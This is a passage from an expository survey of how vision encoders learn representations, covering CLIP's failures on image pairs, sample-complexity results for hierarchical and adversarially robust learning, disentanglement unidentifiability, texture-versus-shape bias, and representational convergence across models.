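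Two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 still differ, and CLIP also computes a vector for each image patch, which its matching score does not use directly. Li, Koh and Du therefore tested whether other systems could extract the missing details from the same encoder, in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024). They compared CLIP with multimodal models that pass CLIP's patch vectors to a language model, and kept the encoder's weights frozen. They scored every system on matching images with text, a different procedure from Tong's. The table also includes a test in which two photographs differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another.

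| System using the same CLIP encoder | MMVP pairs correct (%) | Left or right, single images correct (%) | Left or right, pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP itself | 14.0 | 49.0 | 1.9 |
| Phi-3-V-3.8B | 30.7 | 97.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.0 | 96.6 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 50.0 | 98.1 | 96.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

CLIP's left-right scores are what we would expect if both photographs in a pair had the same representation. The same caption would then score higher for both, so CLIP would get one photograph right and the other wrong in every pair, for 50% of images and 0% of pairs correct. The three multimodal models got nearly all of these pairs right, so the encoder's patch vectors must contain the objects' positions.

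The single summary vector does not seem to provide this information in a usable form. Li and colleagues retrained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector as its visual input, and it answered 8.7% of the left-right pairs correctly, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version with all the patch vectors. Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data, with the encoder frozen, did not help, even when the data included captions with "left" and "right" swapped. Whether CLIP gives two photographs the same representation therefore depends on whether one compares summary vectors or patch vectors.

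The choice of encoder still matters when a model uses patch vectors. Tong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 31.3% when they added DINOv2's patch vectors to CLIP's. But the model still failed on most pairs, and LLaMA-3-V scored 50.0% with CLIP alone in the test by Li and colleagues. Much of the difficulty therefore probably lay in how the rest of the model used the vectors.

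### Later attempts to separate the pairs

Researchers have since tried training the encoder to support image reconstruction. A photograph of a dog can't be reliably reconstructed from a representation that omits which way the dog is facing, so this training rewards keeping details that matching captions may not require. *un²CLIP* (2025) does this by inverting a model that generates images from CLIP's representations. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) combines reconstruction with training that separates different images. On the 135 pairs, the combination improved OpenAI's CLIP by 14.1 points, or 19 pairs, and a similar model, MetaCLIP, by 8.9 points, or 12 pairs. If OpenAI's CLIP started from the 19.3% that Tong and colleagues measured, it still got only about a third of the pairs right after this training.

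*When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) argues that encoders need to balance separating classes with preserving detail. These aims can conflict. If an encoder gives all dogs similar representations, it becomes easier to identify a dog but may become harder to tell which way the dog is facing.

Another approach is to train a new encoder as part of a multimodal model instead of starting with CLIP. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports MMVP scores of 51.3% for a small model trained this way and 63.0% for one trained with about nine times as much computation. If these scores count pairs, they are far higher than the 2023 models' scores. If they count individual questions, the first model is barely better than guessing, and the second is still more than 30 points below the volunteers.

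## How many images does it take to learn which differences matter?

An encoder should ignore some differences between images and preserve others, and it has to learn which are which from its training images. The number of images it needs depends on how much structure the task has. For a task with no structure, no feasible collection would be large enough.

### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose each input to a function can take ten values, and knowing the correct output for one combination of values doesn't help predict the output for any other. Learning the function then takes ten examples if it has one input, 100 if it has two, and $10^d$ if it has $d$. Learning a function of the toy encoder's four-pixel images would take 10,000 examples. For colour photographs with 150,528 pixel values, the number of examples would have 150,529 digits. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse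 of dimensionality.

Assuming that similar images have similar outputs helps little. Petrini (2023) explains in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* that if all we know about a function is a limit on how steeply it can change, the error falls only as $P^{-1/d}$, where $P$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Halving the error then takes $2^d$ times as many examples, or about $10^{15}$ times as many when $d = 50$.

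Photographs fill only a small part of pixel space, but sampling that part densely would still take too many images. Estimates of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe its images, are around 50. At that dimension, having ten million times as many images brings each image's nearest neighbour only about 28% closer. Petrini cautions that such estimates assume that images lie on a smooth surface, which a finite set of photographs cannot confirm.

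Learnable tasks must therefore have some further structure, which Petrini argues is invariance. For example, the label of a toy image might depend only on feature 2, the left-right contrast. If each pixel can take ten evenly spaced values, feature 2 can take only 37, so a network that ignored everything else would have 37 cases to learn instead of 10,000. But the network must first learn what to ignore, which also takes examples.

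### Ignoring small deformations

Bending a photograph so that its parts move by about a pixel rarely changes what it shows. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks learn to ignore such deformations. They generated random smooth deformations $\tau$ and compared their effect with that of random noise $\eta$ that changed the pixel values by the same overall amount:

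$$R_f = \frac{\langle \|f(\tau x) - f(x)\|^2 \rangle}{\langle \|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|^2 \rangle}$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, and the angle brackets stand for the median over test images and random changes. A value of 1 means the network is as sensitive to deformations as to noise.

Untrained networks had values close to 1. After training, modern architectures generally had values between 0.01 and 0.1. A simple network with only fully connected layers instead became relatively more sensitive to deformations during training.

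Across 15 architectures trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the logarithms of $R_f$ and of the test error had a correlation of 0.97. The error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, so a network with an $R_f$ of 0.01 would misclassify about 2% of test images. A better architecture might improve both, so the correlation does not establish that ignoring deformations causes high accuracy. Networks needed about 1,000 training images before $R_f$ started to fall, and it kept falling as the training set grew.

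$R_f$ can fall because a network becomes less sensitive to deformations or because it becomes more sensitive to noise. Petrini and colleagues found that larger training sets always made the networks more sensitive to noise, while sensitivity to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others. The ratio of the two sensitivities predicted accuracy much better than either one alone.

Accurate networks may need steep changes in output near the border between classes. Two images with different labels may differ a lot in irrelevant ways but only slightly in the property that determines the label. A network that ignores the irrelevant differences has to change its output sharply in response to the slight one. Higher accuracy can therefore come with greater sensitivity to some small changes. However, these tests used random noise, so they did not measure vulnerability to adversarial examples.

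### Parts with interchangeable forms

Objects also vary in the form of their parts. A dog's ears may hang or stand up, and the edge of an ear may be light on dark or dark on light. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, for studying how many examples a network needs to learn that such forms are interchangeable.

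Each "image" in this model is a string of symbols generated from its label. The label has $m$ interchangeable forms, each a group of $s$ high-level features, and the model picks one at random. Each of those features in turn has $m$ interchangeable forms, called synonyms, each a group of $s$ lower-level features. After $L$ levels, this produces a string of $s^L$ symbols. The model chooses at random which groups can stand for each feature, then keeps those rules fixed, and no group can stand for two different features. The network receives only the strings and their labels, so it has to learn the levels in between.

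Deep networks learned this task from about

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. The researchers counted the task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing.

With 8 classes, 8 possible symbols at each level, groups of two, $m = 8$ and $L = 3$, each string has eight symbols, and all $8^8$ = 16,777,216 possible strings are valid. The formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible strings. A fourth level would double the length of the strings, raising the number of examples needed eightfold to 32,768 and the number of possible strings to about 280 trillion.

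Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with these settings and measured how far replacing groups with synonyms moved a layer's activations, relative to the distance between the activations for unrelated strings. With few training examples, the swaps changed the activations considerably. This change nearly disappeared at about the training set size where test error dropped. Layers from the second on were insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, and later layers were also insensitive to swaps at higher levels.

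### Why invariance appears at about 4,096 examples

A learner can identify synonyms by counting how often they occur with each label. In the example, the first two symbols form one of 64 pairs, which fall into eight sets of eight synonyms. The choice among synonyms is random and doesn't depend on the label, so with unlimited data, all the pairs in a set would occur equally often with any given label. Pairs that stand for different features would usually have different frequencies.

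In a small training set, chance variation hides these differences. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the relative size of the true differences, with $v$ symbols per level, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}} = \sqrt{\frac{64}{512}} \approx 0.35$$

A given pair occurs with a given class in $P/(n_c m v)$ training examples on average, which is $P/512$ here. The relative chance variation in this count is about 1 divided by the square root of the count. With 410 examples the variation is about 1.1, which is large enough to hide the differences. With 4,096 examples each count averages eight and the variation is 0.35, the same size as the differences. With 40,960 it is 0.11. Setting the chance variation equal to the size of the differences gives $P = n_c m^L$ for any choice of $m$, $v$ and $L$.

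Gradient descent uses the same counts. For a simplified two-layer network that receives only one pair of symbols, the researchers showed that the first training step changes each unit's response to a pair by a weighted sum of that pair's counts with the different classes. With enough examples, synonyms have nearly equal counts, so each unit's responses to them change by nearly the same amount and end up nearly equal. Once the network treats the lowest-level synonyms alike, it has in effect a string of four symbols and two levels left to learn. By the same formula, that takes only 8 × 8² = 512 examples. The lowest level therefore needs the most examples, and the network learns all the levels at about the same training set size.

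This works only if individual parts are informative about the label. When Cagnetta and colleagues arranged the rules so that every group occurred equally often with every class, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. Depth also matters, because two-layer networks needed to train on a fixed share of all possible strings, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length.

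The formula was originally based on experiments and an approximate argument. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi et al., 2026) has since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the task from roughly $m^L$ examples. The proof trains the network one layer at a time and assumes that its layout matches the grouping of the symbols. The paper does not prove that shallow networks must fail.

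### How closely does the model resemble photographs?

For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels ($L$) and between 5 and 15 forms per part ($m$). These assumptions give about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to the number modern networks need. The agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has measured $m$ or $L$ for photographs. With four levels instead of three, the same range of forms would give about 6,000 to 500,000 examples.

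The model also leaves out much of what makes photographs difficult. Its parts have fixed positions, never overlap and change only by switching from one form to another. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points out that all valid strings are equally likely in the basic model, so none are rare, whereas photographs show both common and unusual dogs.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) adds rare forms to the basic model. At one level, the $k$-th most common form occurs with a probability proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. The number of examples needed to learn a form is inversely proportional to its probability, so a form that appears 1% of the time takes ten times as many examples as one that appears 10% of the time. After an initial phase, the error declines gradually,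 in proportion to $P^{-a/(1+a)}$, where $P$ is the number of training examples, instead of dropping suddenly as in the basic model. For $a = 1$, halving the error takes four times as many examples. Experiments with deep networks agreed with this prediction, and many real learning curves also follow a power law.

There is also some evidence from natural images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) studied diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. Models trained on strings from the Random Hierarchy Model learned the lowest-level rules first, and when given too few examples, they produced strings that were consistent locally but not as a whole. The thesis reports the same order of learning in diffusion models trained on natural images and text. This suggests that photographs have a similar hierarchy, but it does not test the formula's numerical predictions.

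Labels may also be an inefficient way to learn the parts. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) analyses networks that predict their own features for hidden or related parts of the input, such as DINO. The label is $L$ levels away from the lowest-level parts, and every random choice in between weakens the correlation between the label and those parts, so detecting it takes $m$ times as many examples. A network that predicts its own features can use each level it has learned to find the next, and the features it compares are always equally close together. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs about $vm^3$ examples regardless of the number of levels.

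With 16 classes, 16 symbols per level, eight forms and six levels, learning from labels would take about 4.2 million examples, predicting the original symbols about 34 million, and predicting features about 8,200. The advantage of predicting features depends on some strings being invalid. In the earlier example with eight symbols, every string is equally likely, so unlabelled strings contain no information about the rules. Predicting features also finds only the features below the label, so the network still needs some labelled examples to connect them to classes. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial strings, including for data2vec, an existing feature-prediction method, but not on photographs.

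### The extra cost of resisting perturbations

A symbol in the Random Hierarchy Model either changes completely or stays the same, so the model cannot represent a slight change in brightness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a different artificial problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* to find out how many more examples resistance to small changes requires. Each input is a point with $d$ coordinates, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

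$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

The unknown vector $\theta$ is the centre of the first class, and $-\theta$ is the centre of the second. The vector $g$ is Gaussian noise, independent in every coordinate. Schmidt and colleagues assume that $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates are about 1 in size, and that $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

One labelled example is then enough for high standard accuracy. Multiplying the example by its label gives a weight vector $w$, and the sign of $w \cdot x$ classifies new points with an error of at most 1%, with high probability. Robust accuracy is harder when an attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. Averaging $n$ examples, each multiplied by its label, keeps the error under attack below 1% if

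$$n \ge c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for a constant $c$ and budgets between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. One example is enough for smaller budgets.

No other method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if $\theta$ is random and $\sigma$ is a suitable constant times $d^{1/4}$, any method given fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples will, on average, misclassify nearly half of all points under attack. This holds even with unlimited computing power. For a fixed $\epsilon$, a hundred times as many dimensions therefore require roughly ten times as many examples.

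A calculation with 10,000 coordinates shows why resisting an attacker takes more examples. Let every coordinate of $\theta$ be +1 or −1, and let $\sigma$ be 5. Each weight learned from a single example is then mostly noise. On a new point from the first class, the useful parts of the weights still add up to a score of about 10,000, while the noise mostly cancels and shifts the score by only about 2,600. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.25 can add up tiny changes as Goodfellow and colleagues described, moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight, noise included. That lowers the score by about 10,200, enough to cancel it. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and reduces the attacker's effect to about 5,400, so most points keep their correct label. Much of the attacker's effect here comes from errors in the weights, which more data would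 remove.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second problem, every coordinate is +1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can be robust after one example. A linear classifier without rounding needs many more. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding step to a network substantially reduced the number of training images it needed for robust accuracy. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

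The square-root-of-$d$ formula does not apply directly to photographs, because its proof assumes independent noise in every coordinate. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the number of pixels, so under the formula the number of examples needed would double. But neighbouring pixels are so similar that the larger image may contain little new information.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of three real image collections. In all three, networks needed considerably more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same standard accuracy. On street-view house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on perturbed images could classify its whole training set correctly even under attack, but on test images it was right 87% of the time without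 an attack and only 47% with one. Those accuracies date from 2018, but we would expect a shortage of data to produce such a large gap between training and test images. More images would probably narrow the gap, though even unlimited data may leave several representations that fit the labels equally well.

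## Why does the training objective not single out a good representation?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a single number, the loss, and very different representations can reach the same loss. For example, a linear classifier can perform equally well on the toy encoder's two named features or on a reversible blend of them, so an objective that measures only the classifier's performance does not favour the named features. Any preference for them has to come from elsewhere, such as the architecture, the optimiser, the choice of images or an extra term in the loss.

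### Two factors and a 45-degree turn

Suppose a program draws discs. For each picture it picks a size $z_1$ and a brightness $z_2$ independently, both from a standard Gaussian distribution, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers follows just one of these factors. An ideal encoder would output $(z_1, z_2)$, but another encoder could turn the axes by 45 degrees and flip one of them:

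$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A large disc of average brightness, with $z = (1, 0)$, then has the representation (0.71, 0.71). Changing only its size changes both numbers.

The pictures give no reason to prefer the first encoder. The probability density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, which equals $u_1^2 + u_2^2$, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second program could pick $u_1$ and $u_2$, convert them into a size and a brightness, and draw the disc. Both programs would produce any given picture with the same probability, so training an encoder only on the pictures could not reveal which program had drawn them.

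Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ that leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but mix them completely:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere}$$

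The factors need not be Gaussian, because one can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate, and convert back. A disc at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness would then be at the 76th percentile on both new factors. A method that uses only the images must entangle at least one of the two sets of factors, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinitely many images would not help.

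The theorem covers every way of generating images from independent factors, including ways that never occur in nature. Photographs may have extra structure that favours size and brightness over blends of the two. Locatello and colleagues accept this and conclude that a method needs inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that suit the data.

### How much depends on the random seed?

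Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders to test how well existing preferences worked. These networks compress an image into a few numbers, here ten, and reconstruct the image from them. The researchers compared six versions of the training objective, each with its own penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained each version with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training, on seven collections of simple pictures whose true factors were known.

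The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Someone without labels would have no reliable way to pick out the lucky runs. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels showed no clear relationship to disentanglement. Settings that did best on one collection also transferred poorly. On a randomly chosen collection and measure, they produced a model that did at least as well as a randomly selected one in only 54.9% of trials.

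They also found no reliable evidence that disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples. That is a weak test of whether disentanglement is useful, because few of the models disentangled the factors well. The networks were also small and trained on simple pictures, so the random seed may matter less for an encoder like DINOv3.

### Labels and shortcuts

Labels remove some of this ambiguity, since they show which differences matter for the task. But Jacobsen and colleagues argued that once any one cue separates the classes in the training set, using more evidence barely lowers the usual loss. That cue may be a shortcut, such as the extra pixel in their training digits, which predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

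A small calculation shows how training can favour one cue when two would do. Let the label $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for elephants. Suppose that in every training image a texture cue has the value $3y$ and a shape cue has the value $y$. A linear model with weights $w_t$ and $w_s$ fits all the labels perfectly whenever

$$3w_t + w_s = 1$$

The weights (0, 1) use only shape, and (1/3, 0) use only texture. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.3, 0.1), which uses both, because each update is a multiple of (3, 1). For a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, the score is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so the model labels it an elephant. Texture determines the label because its signal is larger, even though shape was just as reliable in training.

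Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, give the general result for linear regression. Gradient descent started from zero finds the weights with the smallest norm among all those that fit the data. There is no equally simple result for deep networks, but they tend to learn simple predictive features first. Early in training, a linear classifier can account for all of a network's performance. The notes describe two sets of points that a network could represent equally easily, one of which also has a strong simple cue. The network trained on that set learned the cue and then had much more difficulty learning the rest of the pattern.

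This preference for simplicity is usually helpful. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the training images would do no better than guessing on new ones. But the same preference also leads to shortcuts, some of which may be patterns too faint for people to see.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which cues image classifiers use. They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and four networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

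ImageNet may not require a network to use whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only add up evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its five highest-ranked classes for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the standard network.

They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch-based network reached only 10.0% accuracy on these images, even after training on them. A standard ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and in the test with conflicting cues it now classified images by shape 81% of the time. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage this.

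Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite studies of later models, in which vision transformers relied less on texture and models trained with text used shape more like people do. They also argue that the original test was unfair, for three reasons. The "texture" images also contained colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer spread the texture over the background too, so networks that add up local evidence had more texture than shape to use. And people answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

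Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time instead of making two cues conflict. They cut each of 800 photographs into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled the squares, smoothed away fine texture while keeping strong edges, or removed the colour. Twelve networks and twenty people classified the altered images, with the people this time choosing from written category names. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

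| | 9 squares shuffled (%) | 36 squares shuffled (%) | Texture smoothed (%) | Colour removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

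Shuffling 36 squares did by far the most damage to the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and have no inherent bias towards texture.

However, the comparison between cues is uneven. By their own measurements, shuffling 36 squares reduced an image's shape score to 0.18 of its original value, while smoothing with nearly the same settings reduced its texture score only to 0.52. A network might well lose more accuracy when more of a cue is missing. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as texture, since Geirhos and colleagues allowed a texture to contain small local shapes. According to both studies, older networks depend on small regions of the image more than people do.

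Comparing the two ResNet-50s avoids the problem of unequal cues, because both were tested on the same altered images. They have the same architecture and similar accuracy on the original photographs, 95.4% and 93.1%, but when the photographs are cut into 36 squares and shuffled, one keeps 28% of its accuracy and the other 62%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore did not show how differently they worked. Some of the gap may arise because modern training often includes altered images that resemble shuffled ones.

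Burgert and colleagues also trained the same architecture on other kinds of images. It relied more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on satellite images. Fields and housing estates often differ in texture, so it is reasonable to use texture there. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task and on what may change later.

### The same skull drawn in two ways

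Networks with identical outputs can differ even more internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture. The input is a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and the output is that pixel's colour. Every neuron also has a value at each position, so we can display its activity as a picture too.

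Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, a visitor selected favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm made slightly altered offspring of the networks that produced them. One line of descent led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull's colour at every pixel, and the two skulls look identical.

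In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and later neurons separately represent the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, activity looks like a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it distorts the whole picture. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

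Kumar and colleagues say that the bred networks come close to a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate. They call the opposite a fractured entangled representation. The trained network still looked disorderly when they examined the main directions of variation in each layer and when they changed the weights in random directions. They ran these checks because the trained network might have been just as orderly as the bred ones along directions that don't line up with single neurons, as in the turned toy encoder.

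These differences can affect later learning, as Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found. Their simplest example is the function $|x|$, which a network can compute as

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

If a later weight multiplies this sum, changing that weight alters the slope on both sides at once. Another network might fit the two sides separately and be just as accurate. Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds only on positive $x$, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it back to 1 for 20 rounds, and then measured the error on negative $x$. The network they had built by hand to use the symmetry kept the original function much better than networks that had learned it by gradient descent. However, the hand-built network needed small steps, and it forgot more than the others when the new target was an unrelated saw-tooth.

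They repeated the test with the skull, training only on the area around the mouth. Over 30 rounds, the bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the face drawn by the conventionally trained network gradually deteriorated. The bred network could already produce most of the new targets by changing one weight, which may have helped it. It also forgot less with two targets from an image-editing program, but by one measure this advantage took 14 to 26 rounds to appear.

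These experiments show that networks with the same perfect output can have very different internal representations, and that the difference can matter once training continues. They do not show that large vision encoders are fractured. Each network was trained on only one picture, so its training did not reward treating symmetry as a general property of faces. Training on millions of faces might do so, a possibility that Kumar and colleagues raise but do not test. Visitors also chose the skull because a bred network happened to draw it well, and the trained network had to copy the result. For large models, Kumar and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, such as an image generator that could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's, which other flaws could also explain.

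### Altered copies decide what an encoder ignores

Self-supervised methods that match altered copies of a photograph, as the original DINO does, also depend on a choice about which differences matter. Someone has to choose the alterations, such as cropping, blurring or recolouring. In its simplest form, the matching part of the loss is

$$\|R(t(x)) - R(t'(x))\|_2^2$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are two randomly chosen alterations. The rest of the objective stops the encoder from giving every image the same vector. If the alterations include recolouring, a red car and its blue copy should have the same representation. Any feature that encodes the car's colour raises the loss, so training pushes the encoder to discard it. That is useful for recognising cars but harmful for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

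In the toy encoder, the choice of alteration determines which of the two features the encoder keeps. The striped image has the representation (150, 100). Brightening every pixel by 20 gives (170, 100), and mirroring the image gives (150, −100). If the training copies differ in brightness, matching them penalises feature 1 but not feature 2. If they are mirror images, matching them penalises only feature 2. The same photographs and formula can therefore train the encoder to ignore either brightness or left-right contrast.

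In practice, many methods apply the matching loss to the output of a small extra network and discard that network after training. The layer before it, which serves as the representation, can therefore keep some colour information. CLIP can also lose image details, because its training rarely rewards keeping those that the captions leave out.

Lehman and Stanley tested a related kind of matching in networks that draw a butterfly. During initial training, they penalised differences between a network's activations at mirror-image positions on the left and right. This reduced later forgetting by 47%. Matching the top and bottom halves, which are not symmetric in the butterfly, increased forgetting. An extra term in the loss can therefore improve a representation, but someone has to know which differences the network should ignore. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to reduce the need for this knowledge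 by learning an extra loss that favours regular activation patterns like those in Picbreeder networks.

### Do large models end up alike anyway?

The training objective allows many representations, but this would matter less if all good encoders ended up with the same one. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that something like this is happening, in their Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, models become more alike as they grow and improve, even if some process images and others text, because they all approximate the structure of the same world.

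Testing this requires a way to compare vectors that may have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes. Researchers therefore compare relations between images. The mutual nearest neighbours method finds each image's $k$ nearest images in both encoders and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. If a rabbit's two nearest images are a hare and a fox in one encoder, and a hare and a lawn in the other, the rabbit's score is 0.5. With ten neighbours among 1,000 images, the score expected by chance is about 0.01.

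Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all pairs of images. In its linear form, with one row per image in the matrices $X$ and $Y$ and every column shifted to have a mean of zero, it is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of similarities match perfectly, up to scale. Unrelated representations can score well above zero, however. If both encoders output $p$ independent random numbers for each of $n$ images, the expected score is about $p/(n+p)$. With 768 numbers and 1,000 images that is 0.43, and with 10,000 images it is 0.07. Real features are correlated, so the exact values differ, but a raw score means little without such a baseline.

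A third method, model stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, then measures how well the combined network performs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls it a rigorous test of whether representations are interchangeable. Because the connecting layer is trained, good performance shows that this layer can translate one representation into the other, even if the two look different at first.

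### Tests for and against convergence

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the evidence for convergence is already overwhelming, and notes that models with more similar representations tend to perform better. But it acknowledges that different measures give inconsistent results and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

Some of the measured similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training had made them less alike. Untrained networks of similar design may produce similar outputs because they process the same input in much the same way. The study still found convergence among trained models, mostly in how they processed their inputs, and it was strongest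 on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. It did not test vision encoders, for which training may have a different effect.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines the original claim from what it calls an Aristotelian view. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), that paper deals with the baseline problem by calibrating similarity scores against those for randomly paired inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* treats each similarity measure as a separate test of what two models share. It proposes that the objective and the training procedure decide which tests independently trained models reliably pass. On this view, an objective determines some properties of a representation and leaves others open, so asking whether models converge in general is too vague.

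Averages over many images can also hide disagreement. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models disagree about each image, and shows that selecting images by this measure can change how similar vision models appear to language models. A single convergence score therefore depends partly on which images are in the test.

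### Agreement is not quality

Even if models all converged on the same representation, that would not make it a good one, because models that learn from similar photographs with similar objectives can pick up the same shortcuts. The four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested had different architectures, but all of them chose texture more often than shape, while people almost always chose shape.

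Similarity tests also mostly use ordinary images, and encoders that represent these images similarly can still differ on others, as Feather and colleagues found with metamers. A high similarity score on photographs is therefore weak evidence that two encoders ignore the same changes to an image.

Mutual nearest neighbours and CKA cannot detect rotations. The encoder that outputs size and brightness and the one that outputs their two blends would score a perfect 1 on both measures, because rotating the axes leaves all distances and similarities unchanged. Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone cannot resolve this ambiguity. Even if every encoder converged on the same distances, each could still mix the factors in its own way.

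Only a comparison with people's judgments can show whether a shared representation orders images as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues made this comparison in a 2023 study, cited by Burgert and colleagues, and found that the match with people's concepts depended more on a model's training signal than on its size.

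## Do networks rely on predictive patterns that people cannot see?

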